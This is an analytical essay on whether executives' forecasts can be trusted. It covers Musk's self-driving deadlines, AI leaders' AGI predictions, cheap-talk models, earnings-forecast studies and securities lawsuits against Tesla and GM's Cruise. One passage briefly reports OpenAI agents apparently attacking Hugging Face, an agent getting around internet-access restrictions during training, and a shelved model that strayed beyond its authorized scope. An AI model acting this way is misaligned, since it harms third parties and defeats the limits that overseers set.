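Even a modest bias makes "near" a broad message. With *b* at 0.1, a leader whose project is 31 percent complete says the same thing as one who is almost finished. A leader who honestly kept to this arrangement could say "near" for most of a project's life, which is roughly what Musk did. Listeners could still infer that the project was past roughly its first third, but not whether it was making progress.

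In this model, the leader doesn't fool the listener on average. The listener believes 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages to the correct 0.5. The bias only makes the leader's statements less informative, and both sides would do better if the leader could be held to the exact truth. Even a selfish leader therefore has a reason to accept resolution criteria in advance.

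The model provides no way to measure *b*, and nobody publishes its value for Musk or Amodei. It also generously assumes that the leader wants the listener to be only a little too optimistic. A leader who is selling shares tomorrow may want the listener to be as optimistic as possible whatever the truth is, and then nothing the leader says about progress on a single project can be informative. Even when an arrangement exists in which the leader's words are informative, there is always another in which they are unrelated to the truth and the listener rightly ignores them.

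A comparison can be informative even when a conflict of interest makes a date worthless. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. An honest comparison in this example raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A company leader may similarly have little reason to mislead people about which of two capabilities will come first, even if both dates are too early. The argument fails if the company makes more money from one capability than from the other.

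### Repetition, reputation and credulous listeners

Crawford and Sobel's leader speaks only once, whereas company leaders make new forecasts every few months. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) describe earlier work by Stocken on a manager and investors who repeat the same exchange. In that work, the manager almost always tells the truth if later accounts are good enough to check the forecast, the manager is patient, and investors judge the record over a long enough period.

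Tesla seems to meet at least two of those conditions. Anyone could see whether there were a million robotaxis, and Musk made forecasts for more than ten years. Under the theory, his forecasts should have been better. Perhaps he was sincerely wrong, so the threat of losing trust couldn't have helped him. Or perhaps he had little trust to lose because the people who mattered to him didn't hold the misses against him. AGI doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has agreed on how to tell whether it has arrived.

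A good record doesn't fully protect listeners either. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel considered a listener who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can gain by building trust with accurate advice for a long time, then lying when the stakes are high enough. An AI company's correct forecasts about small product releases should therefore count for less when it forecasts AGI just before raising a hundred billion dollars. Those small forecasts are also easier to get right, as Musk's and Waymo's records show.

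The model also omits people who simply believe what they hear. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an audience that mixes such people with listeners who understand the speaker's motives. One of its main applications is a company addressing the stock market, because a share price depends on the whole audience and the speaker cares about the audience's average belief.

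Their result is simple when losses are quadratic. If *b* is the speaker's bias and *p* is the credulous share of the audience, the speaker exaggerates by *b*/*p*. If a project is at 0.3, the bias is 0.1 and half the audience is credulous, the speaker says 0.5. The credulous half believes it, the sophisticated half correctly works out 0.3, and the average is 0.4, which is what the speaker wanted. If only a quarter are credulous, the speaker has to say 0.7 to get the same average. Having fewer believers can therefore lead to more exaggeration, because the speaker has to shift each believer's estimate further.

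In Kartik and colleagues' model, sophisticated listeners lose nothing, because they can easily undo exaggeration that follows a known rule. This result assumes that claims have no upper limit. When there is one, listeners can infer the truth only up to some point below it. Forecast dates have a limit, since nobody can say that the cars will be ready earlier than now. Once exaggeration has pushed everyone's forecast to "next year," a listener can't work out from the forecasts how far along each project is.

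Lying also has consequences that cheap-talk models leave out, including legal penalties and the speaker's discomfort. Kartik and colleagues show that if these consequences worsen quickly as the lie gets bigger, they can make a speaker's exaggeration predictable in much the same way.

### What happens when managers forecast earnings

These ideas can be tested on company earnings forecasts, which come from hundreds of speakers and can be checked against audited results. Rogers and Stocken took each company's first forecast of annual earnings per share in a given year, from 1996 to 2000. Their sample had 955 forecasts from 600 companies, made on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. From each forecast, they subtracted the earnings per share the company later reported, then divided the difference by its share price.

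Managers of companies in financial trouble, who need to persuade investors to keep them on, made more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy companies. Managers in industries dominated by a few firms, who would like to discourage new competitors, made more pessimistic ones. Both effects were stronger when the company's earnings were harder to predict, since outsiders then can't easily tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one. The evidence for this pattern was very strong for financial trouble (a t-statistic of 9, where anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance) and weaker but clear for industry concentration (3.3).

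Forecasts made further ahead were also more optimistic, even though all concerned the current year. A manager's previous errors were surprisingly poor predictors of the next one. The relationship was positive but could easily have been chance (a t-statistic of 1.5), partly because more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier error to compare. This is a reason not to rely entirely on a track record, although Musk's is longer and more one-sided than most in the study.

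When a manager forecast more than analysts expected, the share price rose less if the company's circumstances suggested that the forecast was too optimistic. Over the following 30 trading days, there was no sign that investors had discounted the forecast too much or too little.

Investors were worse at handling bad news. They initially took forecasts below analysts' expectations at face value, although these were about as optimistic as the good-news forecasts. The average error was 1.8 percent of the share price for bad news and 1.5 percent for good news. Prices then drifted toward the right level over the next six weeks. A manager who admits that things are going badly may still understate how badly, so when a company announces a delay of a few months, the real delay may be longer.

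In the version they published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken tested four incentives, including managers' trading in their own shares, and reached the same general conclusions about managers and investors. Other researchers disagree about how investors treat bad news. Accounting Today's *Study Finds Investors Distrust Negative Forecasts* covers one study in which researchers concluded that investors find bad-news forecasts less credible than good-news ones and mark the shares down further because of it.

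Forecasts about driverless cars and AGI should leave more room for bias than earnings forecasts do, because the uncertainty is much greater, the dates are further away and no auditor will settle whether the forecast came true. Investors also have less evidence to help them correct for that bias. They learned to discount earnings forecasts after seeing thousands of them come true or fail, but no company has yet built AGI.

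However, a 1995 study by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson found that companies issued unbiased forecasts when they were about to raise money, when the threat of lawsuits is severe. Rogers and Stocken left out managers' motive to raise money because of this finding. If it holds for AI companies, a share prospectus should be more sober than a podcast interview with the same chief executive, and Mowshowitz's complaint about the tone of Anthropic's S-1 suggests that it is.

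### Spending money on the forecast

If companies can announce dates they don't believe, it makes sense to look at what they do. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe what it implies. AI companies have made some very expensive decisions, but such a decision supports a particular date only if the company would have acted differently had it expected a later one.

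Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over terms that run into 2029. Once all of the SpaceXAI capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, it will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That yearly amount is more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The Los Angeles Times put Anthropic's total planned spending at $518 billion, based on a draft of the prospectus that leaked in September, while Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the public filing.

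Signing those contracts implies that a company doesn't expect demand for AI to collapse next year, but they would also make sense for one that expected steady growth in ordinary business software and no AGI until the 2040s. The Amazon contract is a commitment to buy computing power for ten years, which is a long time if one expects the whole economy to have been transformed by 2028. Much of the money also belongs to other people. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so the commitments are still mostly promises to pay later out of revenue or new investment.

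GM, Ford and Lyft also spent heavily to meet self-driving deadlines that they then missed. That spending gave them another reason to keep telling investors that the technology was close.

Halting work is a more interesting signal, because it costs a company money and gives competitors time. OpenAI did so more than once in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents were found to have probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with outside tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

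These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought its existing models could do serious damage, but much weaker evidence of when it expects AGI. A company would stop after an incident like that whether it thought AGI was one year away or ten, and it might stop mainly to reassure regulators and customers. GM also suspended Cruise's cars after one dragged a pedestrian, and people didn't take that as a sign that driverless cars would soon be widespread.

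OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI must have thought that releasing it would be worse than losing the sales, so the concern was probably real. But the decision can support a later date for AGI as easily as an earlier one. The model may have been very capable, yet OpenAI couldn't make it dependable enough to sell. Karpathy's account of self-driving suggests that dependability is the part that takes years.

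Supporting a slower pace requires less sacrifice than any of the other signals. In September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk echoed him. Each would have given something up by slowing down alone, but a company can safely call for a slowdown that it doesn't expect its rivals to accept. If they did accept, the companies already in front might keep their lead, so even a leading company that expected AGI much later could find the proposal attractive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's S-1 commits the company to admitting outside evaluators, but says the rest of Amodei's plan has to apply across the industry. Admitting evaluators requires some sacrifice now, and they may eventually give outsiders a better idea of how capable the models are, though they too would have to guess at a date.

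## Finding out what a missed date costs the speaker

A company leader who expected to pay for a wrong date would have good reason to be careful about naming one. Tesla's investors and customers have sued over statements about self-driving, as have GM's investors. No court in those cases has yet ordered anyone to pay for a missed date. The plaintiffs have got further when they could argue that a company misdescribed what its cars could already do.

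### What an investor has to prove

American investors who think a company has deceived them usually sue for securities fraud under federal Rule 10b-5. Judge Shalina Kumar set out the requirements in her March 2025 ruling on GM and Cruise, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (available on FindLaw). Investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that it did so with a guilty state of mind (scienter). They must also show that the statement was connected with trading in the shares, that they relied on it, and that it caused them to lose money.

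A missed date doesn't meet the first requirement, that the statement was false when the speaker made it. Someone who says in January that the cars will be ready by December may turn out to be wrong. The investors need evidence from January, such as a test report showing that the software was years from being ready.

Scienter means either an intent to defraud or "deliberate recklessness," which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, describes as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care." A judge initially assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true, then asks whether guilt explains them at least as well as innocence does.

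The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally stops investors who sue a company from demanding its documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is good enough to proceed. Until then they depend on former employees, leaks and public records, so they may be right about what the executives knew but unable to show it.

### The safe harbor and puffery

The same statute created the safe harbor, which gives companies extra protection for forward-looking statements, including forecasts, plans, goals and the assumptions behind them. A company can qualify in either of two ways.

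One is to identify the statement as forward-looking and add meaningful cautionary language, which means naming important reasons the outcome might differ. A bare warning that "results may vary" isn't enough. On an earnings call, executives can refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings.

The other way requires no warning. Investors lose unless they prove the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Proving recklessness would be enough for an ordinary statement, but not for a forecast.

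Suppose a chief executive forecasts driverless cars within a year without asking the engineers, who would have said five. The executive is protected even without a warning, because the executive didn't actually know the date was wrong. Even if the engineers had said five years and the executive announced one anyway, many courts would dismiss the claim as long as the company had given good enough warnings. These courts treat adequate warnings and lack of actual knowledge as alternative defenses, so if the warnings are adequate, they don't ask what the speaker believed. Courts disagree about whether a warning can be meaningful if it leaves out a problem the company already knows about.

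The Ninth Circuit applied these rules to a missed target in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). In 2017 Tesla said it aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year and was on track to do so. It reached that rate about six months late. The investors said Musk knew from his own staff that the factory was nowhere near ready.

The plaintiffs lost because the judges reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable, so saying that the company is "on track" only repeats the goal. The safe harbor therefore covered both statements. Tesla would have lost that protection only if it had added a false, concrete claim about the present or the past, such as how many cars the line had built that week. The distinction between a forecast and a target matters when scoring a speaker's record, but it makes little difference here because both are forward-looking.

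Companies also have a defense for statements too vague to be meaningfully true or false. Courts call these puffery and assume that no reasonable investor would rely on them, so a vague boast is legally safer than a modest claim with a number attached. In the Tesla case described below, the trial judge counted "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as puffery, but not Musk's remark that the safety of Tesla's cars "bears out in the statistics," because someone could check it.

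### How the Tesla investors lost

The main investor case over Musk's self-driving statements covered 2019 to 2023, a period that included the million-robotaxi forecast and several others that missed. The investors challenged statements about when full autonomy would arrive, what the software could do, and how safe it was. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on September 30, 2024. *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta*, a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, summarizes her decision along with other cases. On December 2, 2025, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with the result in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, but for partly different reasons.

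| Subject | Trial judge, September 2024 | Ninth Circuit, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When full autonomy would arrive | The safe harbor applied | At least four of eight statements were opinions that the investors hadn't shown to be insincere; they hadn't shown the rest to be false |
| What the software could do | The investors had no specific evidence from the time that it was false | "Capable of zero intervention drives" didn't mean full autonomy, and Musk had said that he still had to intervene |
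| How safe it was | Some statements were puffery; the investors hadn't shown the rest to be false | Tesla required an attentive driver, so Musk was comparing a driver who had the software with one who didn't |
| What Musk knew | No adequate evidence of scienter | No adequate evidence of scienter |

The trial judge first had to decide whether Tesla could use the safe harbor. A company loses it for three years after being ordered not to break the anti-fraud rules again. Tesla had earlier settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but that settlement involved a rule about disclosure procedures. The judge held that this was not an anti-fraud rule, so Tesla kept its protection.

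The appeal judges never reached that question, because they didn't need the safe harbor to reject the claims about Musk's dates. They relied on *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on opinions. Under *Omnicare*, an investor can challenge an opinion by showing that the speaker didn't hold it, that it contains a false fact, or that the speaker hid facts that undermine its basis. The Tesla investors hadn't shown any of the three.

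The investors also relied on what Tesla had told the California DMV, including its comments in March 2021. Those comments are good evidence that Musk was more optimistic than his engineers, but they did little to help the investors in court. The judges said the comments couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements had been false when he made them. They also pointed out that Tesla had not told the DMV his timeline was impossible, and that the company was discussing only one feature, driving on city streets.

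Former employees' accounts helped the investors no more than the DMV's records did. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), one said that Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerations. The trial judge found this too vague, and the appeal judges said the investors were speculating about what Musk himself knew and when. Musk said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but nobody could identify a document or conversation in which he learned that a date was wrong.

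Musk's large share sales didn't help the investors' case either, because he sold after the bad news came out and needed money to buy Twitter. The judges gave more weight to Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned.

The ruling was unpublished, so it generally isn't binding in later cases. The panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*. In April 2026 Tesla asked a court to dismiss a newer suit by other investors over its self-driving claims, saying it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

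These decisions are not a reason to believe Musk's next forecast. The judges found that the investors had too little evidence of fraud to continue their case, without finding that his dates were reasonable. Someone who only wants to know when the cars will be ready can give the DMV comments and ten years of missed deadlines much more weight than a fraud court could.

### Why Cruise's investors got further

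GM's investors sued over statements about Cruise's robotaxis made between February 2021 and November 2023. Judge Kumar's March 2025 ruling dealt mostly with claims about what the cars could already do, and not all of those claims had the same outcome.

The investors said that "fully driverless" was false because Cruise's remote staff helped the cars so often. They cited a report of 1.5 workers for every vehicle, with someone stepping in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed most of this claim because GM and Cruise had explained that the phrase meant nobody was in the driver's seat, and the cars did run that way.

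The judge let the investors' claim about "Level 4" continue. Under SAE's definition, a Level 4 car must do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for and stop safely if something fails. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic until employees retrieved them. If so, the cars may not have met the definition.

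Kumar still dismissed the claims against most of the executives. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had attended Cruise's board meetings and received regular updates, but the investors couldn't show that she had seen the facts that made "Level 4" doubtful. Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive in 2021, had said that the cars worked with "the human out of the loop." Kumar thought investors could reasonably take that to mean no human help at all, but she dismissed the claim against him for the same reason as the claim against Barra.

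Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, and Wayne West, the chief operating officer, had to face the Level 4 claim. According to the investors, both received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, as well as briefings on the worst safety risks. Kumar contrasted this with the Tesla case, where the investors hadn't identified any such documents that reached Musk.

A separate claim over the October 2023 crash also survived against Vogt and Cruise. Cruise had told journalists that its car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but left out that the car then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. An internal investigation found that Vogt knew about the dragging and had insisted on approving what Cruise told the media. Cruise also made a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department over the crash, according to *GM, Cruise Say DPA Has No Bearing On Securities Fraud Suit* (Chiem,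 2024). Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on a criminal case while the company meets certain conditions.

GM is no longer a defendant in the investor case. Kumar had at first let some claims against it continue because its lawyers hadn't challenged them in time. Those claims concerned statements that Cruise's technology was ready for a revenue-generating robotaxi business, including Vogt's 2022 remark that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue." In February 2026 Kumar dismissed them too because nobody at GM had made the statements, but her decision did not clear Cruise or Vogt. GM's law firm, Paul, Weiss, announced the dismissal in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) confirms it.

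Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), lawyers at the firm Cooley, take a cynical view of the case in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*. They say that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant much the same thing, and that the claim about the technical term survived because the judge found the term hard to evaluate. That isn't quite right, because Judge Kumar had no trouble following SAE's definition and explained why the alleged facts might not meet it. She also found Ammann's plain-English "human out of the loop" plausibly false. The companies got into difficulty over terms with a definite meaning, technical or not. Even so, Pao and colleagues are probably right that companies will respond by being less precise.

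### Tesla's product names and its buyers

Regulators and customers can challenge a product description more directly because they don't have to prove securities fraud. In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving." By September 2024, the DMV's case had survived an early challenge, and federal prosecutors and the SEC were investigating similar questions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024). In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, but it held off on suspending Tesla's license to sell cars in the state to give the company time to fix the problem. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

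Changing a product name is a small penalty for a company of Tesla's size, but no court or regulator has made Tesla do as much over a missed date.

The buyers' case began with Thomas LoSavio, who paid $8,000 for self-driving features on a Model S after seeing two of Musk's statements from 2016, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Musk had said that the cars already had the hardware needed for Level 5, and had predicted that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country within about a year.

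In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a class action over the hardware statement but not over the cross-country one. In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, so claims of a few thousand dollars each become worth pursuing. The judge thought that nearly everyone who spent that much on the package would have read about it on Tesla's website, since Tesla sells directly to customers and is the main source of information about its cars (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

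The hardware claim looks strong on the facts. According to *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla*, by the buyers' own lawyers at Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, Tesla has replaced its self-driving computer several times since 2016, and Musk admitted in 2024 that customers who had bought the package might need new hardware.

But the Ninth Circuit ruled on October 16, 2026 that the case could not proceed as a class action, as Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*. The judges said there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on the website (Chiem, 2026). They did not decide whether the statement was false. LoSavio can continue alone, but few other customers will hire a lawyer to recover $8,000.

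Another group of buyers had filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in June that also focuses on the hardware. They face the same question about who saw what.

A company takes a greater legal risk by saying what its product does now than by saying when it will do more. In both the investor and the buyer cases, the legal claims that went furthest concerned statements about the present. The risk is still not very high, since the Tesla investors lost on present capabilities as well as dates, and most of the claims against GM and Cruise failed. The speakers in serious legal trouble were those who had received regular reports that appeared to contradict what they said.

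### Where AI companies stand

The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The AI companies therefore differ in whether it covers their forecasts.

| Company | Status in December 2026 | Does the safe harbor cover its leaders' forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | Yes |
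| Anthropic | Sold shares to the public in November 2026 | Not for the offering or its time as a private company; generally yes from now on |
| OpenAI | Private; filed confidentially in June, but has signaled a delay | No |

Being outside the safe harbor probably matters less than it seems. Investors would still need to prove that an OpenAI forecast was false when Altman made it, and that he knew this or was deliberately reckless. If he said "I think," they would have to meet *Omnicare*'s standard for opinions too. An older, judge-made rule also lets courts dismiss a claim because of the company's warnings.

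Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for an important false statement in its IPO registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. This is the toughest rule that applies to anything an AI company publishes, but it covers only the registration statement, so a company has good reason to keep AGI dates out of that document and give them in interviews and essays instead.

*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, so its protection for sincere opinions applies there too. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering in question. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues explain in *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* that this can become very difficult once insiders are free to sell and their shares mix with the rest. Anthropic's early buyers will therefore find it easier to sue than people who buy next year. Since September 2025 the SEC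 has also been willing to let companies go public with a rule requiring shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration, which could prevent class actions altogether.

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast to the White House shows how little legal risk a company takes by predicting a date. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the spring of 2027, an investor who sues will have to explain why a letter sent to the government about 20 months before the IPO was about the shares, and then show that Anthropic didn't believe the forecast.

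The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are only partly relevant to that date. Warnings about catastrophe cover what powerful AI might do once it exists, so they don't alert investors that the technology may come late. Tesla's warnings helped it because they were about delay. The passages about slow or failed progress are therefore the useful ones to compare with an interview. If they describe a serious chance of long delays while the chief executive is naming a year, the filing deserves more weight, because the company faces stricter liability for it. OpenAI's filing is confidential, so the public can't compare its list of risks with Altman's dates.

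Investors are suing more companies over AI. Pao and colleagues count seven such cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025. Many allege "AI-washing," where a company claims AI abilities it doesn't have, so they concern present abilities rather than forecasts. A 2025 decision suggests that the way AI leaders usually talk about the future is legally safe. A judge dismissed claims against the software company GitLab partly because its executives had kept saying "we believe," "we think" and "we feel."

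The term "AGI" is also closer to "superhuman" than to "Level 4," because it has no published standard that a court could apply. A leader who defined it precisely, with a test and a date, would help listeners but also give a future plaintiff a clearer basis for a claim. The extra risk is small for a forecast, which the safe harbor or *Omnicare* would still help protect, but larger for a statement that a company's current model has already passed the test.

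### What speakers lose outside court

Share prices can react to a delay within hours. On July 11, 2024, Bloomberg reported that Tesla would postpone its robotaxi unveiling from August to October, and the shares fell more than 8 percent that day. They fell almost 9 percent after the event itself, which many investors thought lacked detail. By mid-December they were at a record high. The presidential election had a lot to do with the recovery, but it shows that a speaker can disappoint investors twice over the same product and still be wealthier a few months later.

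Over the longer run, missed deadlines have done Tesla little harm. In November 2025, after it had missed more than half a dozen self-driving deadlines, investors still valued the company at a very large multiple of its earnings, and three quarters of voting shareholders approved Musk's new pay award. Perhaps they had already discounted his dates and were buying the stock for the chance that he would eventually succeed. If so, another missed date gave them no new information and no reason to sell.

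GM's experience was similar while Cruise was only late. Cruise missed its 2019 launch date, yet by February 2021 it was worth about $30 billion, according to the investors' complaint. The heavy losses resulted from the 2023 crash, in which a pedestrian was injured, and from a misleading account of how the injury happened. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars, and Vogt and West left. GM's shares fell by about 2.3, 4.8 and 3 percent on three days as the news came out. GM closed the robotaxi business a year later.

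Customers who paid in advance have the strongest reason to punish Tesla for a missed date but the least power to do it, because Tesla already has their money. They can still refuse to buy another Tesla. Subscribers can cancel at any time, so Tesla has more to lose by disappointing them than by disappointing someone who paid $15,000 in 2022. AI companies also charge mostly by subscription or usage, but their customers pay for what the models do now. A business that uses Claude to write software has no reason to leave if AGI doesn't arrive in early 2027, as long as the software is good.

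Damage to reputation is harder to measure. Musk is now well known for missing dates, and journalists routinely mention his record when they report a new forecast. That probably makes his forecasts less useful to him, but he still makes them. An AI leader who names a date for AGI risks some embarrassment if it passes, but staying silent while competitors promise AGI within two years may drive away investors and recruits immediately.

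### Whether the law should punish more misses

Congress had a reasonable case for the safe harbor. Before 1995, companies complained that lawyers sued them almost automatically whenever a share price fell, and that settling was often cheaper than winning. An executive who might be sued over every missed forecast could avoid the risk by not making forecasts. Investors would then know less, because even an optimistic insider usually knows more about a project than they do. People also tend to think a failure was predictable once it has happened, so a jury could easily mistake an honest miss for a lie.

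The earnings forecasts that Rogers and Stocken studied give this argument some support. They all date from after the law passed, and investors could still learn from them despite the bias. The unbiased forecasts from companies about to raise money count against the argument, since a serious threat of lawsuits may have kept those forecasts accurate.

The protection is hardest to defend when a speaker knows that a forecast is false but attaches good enough warnings. In 2005 another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, called this a limited "license to defraud" in a case about the engineering company Stone & Webster. Honest forecasters don't need this protection, but its supporters reply that without it, every plaintiff would claim that the speaker secretly knew better, and companies would have to spend years in court answering the accusation.

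The defense is also weaker for AGI than for earnings, because people may never agree on whether a chief executive's AGI forecast came true, and so can't count a miss against the next one. Congress could remove protection for forecasts that the speaker knew to be false and keep it for honest ones. But an honest leader might have to pay lawyers for years to prove that honesty, which is the expense Congress was trying to prevent in 1995.

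## Scoring AI executives' forecasts of AGI and nearer milestones

AI leaders' forecasts have done better than Musk's self-driving forecasts, though not as well as some of those leaders claim. A few came true, and at least one now looks too cautious. Most of the dates for AGI haven't arrived, so the forecasts outsiders can score today are mainly about nearer milestones, such as how much code AI would write by a certain month.

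### Deadlines that have passed

Many of these statements use "may" or "could," so no outcome can prove them wrong. The table therefore includes each speaker's hedge. Where a speaker gave a range, the deadline is the later date.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Hedge | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Jul 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | "I think" | Jul 2025 | Missed |
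| Amodei, Aug 2023 | AI that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | "Could" | Aug 2026 | Met |
| Musk, Apr 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "My guess," "probably" | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, Jan 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | "May" | Dec 2025 | First half met, second half doubtful |
| Zuckerberg, Jan 2025 | Meta and others have AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | "Probably" | Dec 2025 | Loose reading: met. Strict reading: missed |
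| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | "I think" | Sep 2025 | Missed, except perhaps on the loosest count at Anthropic |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes essentially all of the code | "May" | Mar 2026 | Had not happened |
| Zuckerberg, Apr 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's Llama models | "I would guess" | Oct 2026 | Can't be scored without a figure from Meta |
| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | An automated AI research intern | A goal | Sep 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

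Musk told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, counts Musk's 2024 forecast of AI "smarter than any one human" as a miss. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars but got no reply. People usually take "smarter than any one human" to mean better at thinking in general, though Musk gave no test and a defender could point to chess, where computers have beaten every human for decades. Figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* imply that Claude succeeded at only about a quarter of Anthropic staff's most open-ended programming tasks in late 2025. The success rate had reached 76 percent by May 2026, so Musk was wrong about the date at a time when the technology was improving very quickly.

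Amodei's 2023 forecast is the clearest success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold, and chose one that a listener could check by talking to a model for an hour. In a second interview in February 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told him that he had been right. Patel also said he was unsatisfied, because he had expected a system that good at conversation to automate large parts of white-collar work, and that had not happened.

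Altman's forecast, from his essay *Reflections*, has a similar problem. By the end of 2025, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) were doing a lot of programming, but it is much less clear whether they had materially changed what companies produced. Even Amodei, who had reason to be impressed, told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 5 percent in mid-2025, too little to notice.

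Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his first forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast, where he said that AI would probably be able to work as a mid-level engineer in 2025. On a loose reading, the forecast came true, because some engineers at AI companies had stopped writing code by hand by the end of that year. But a mid-level engineer also decides how to approach an unclear problem and notices when the work has gone wrong, and the agents of 2025 often needed a person to do both.

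Eight of the nine forecasts can be scored if "may" and "could" count as predictions. One came true on any reading, and four more came true only on loose readings, so the hit rate is between 13 and 63 percent, compared with 0 to 10 percent for Tesla's self-driving deadlines. The range is wider for the AI forecasts because their wording is more open to interpretation. The sample is small and favors memorable statements. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements by 30 people, but it can't be used to calculate a hit rate because it includes only misses.

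### Who was writing 90 percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI was not far from writing 90 percent of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

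He didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about jobs across the economy, and he then said that AI would eventually do everything people do in every industry, so most listeners would have understood him to mean code in general. Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90 percent of all code produced. A photo caption in the same article omitted his "may" and reported him as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

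On that reading, the forecast missed by a wide margin. Four months after the deadline, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20 to 40 percent in most businesses other than Anthropic. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), published the same week, cited a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 percent of US programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

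Amodei later defended the forecast by applying it mainly to his own company. In September 2025, as the deadline passed, he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 percent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

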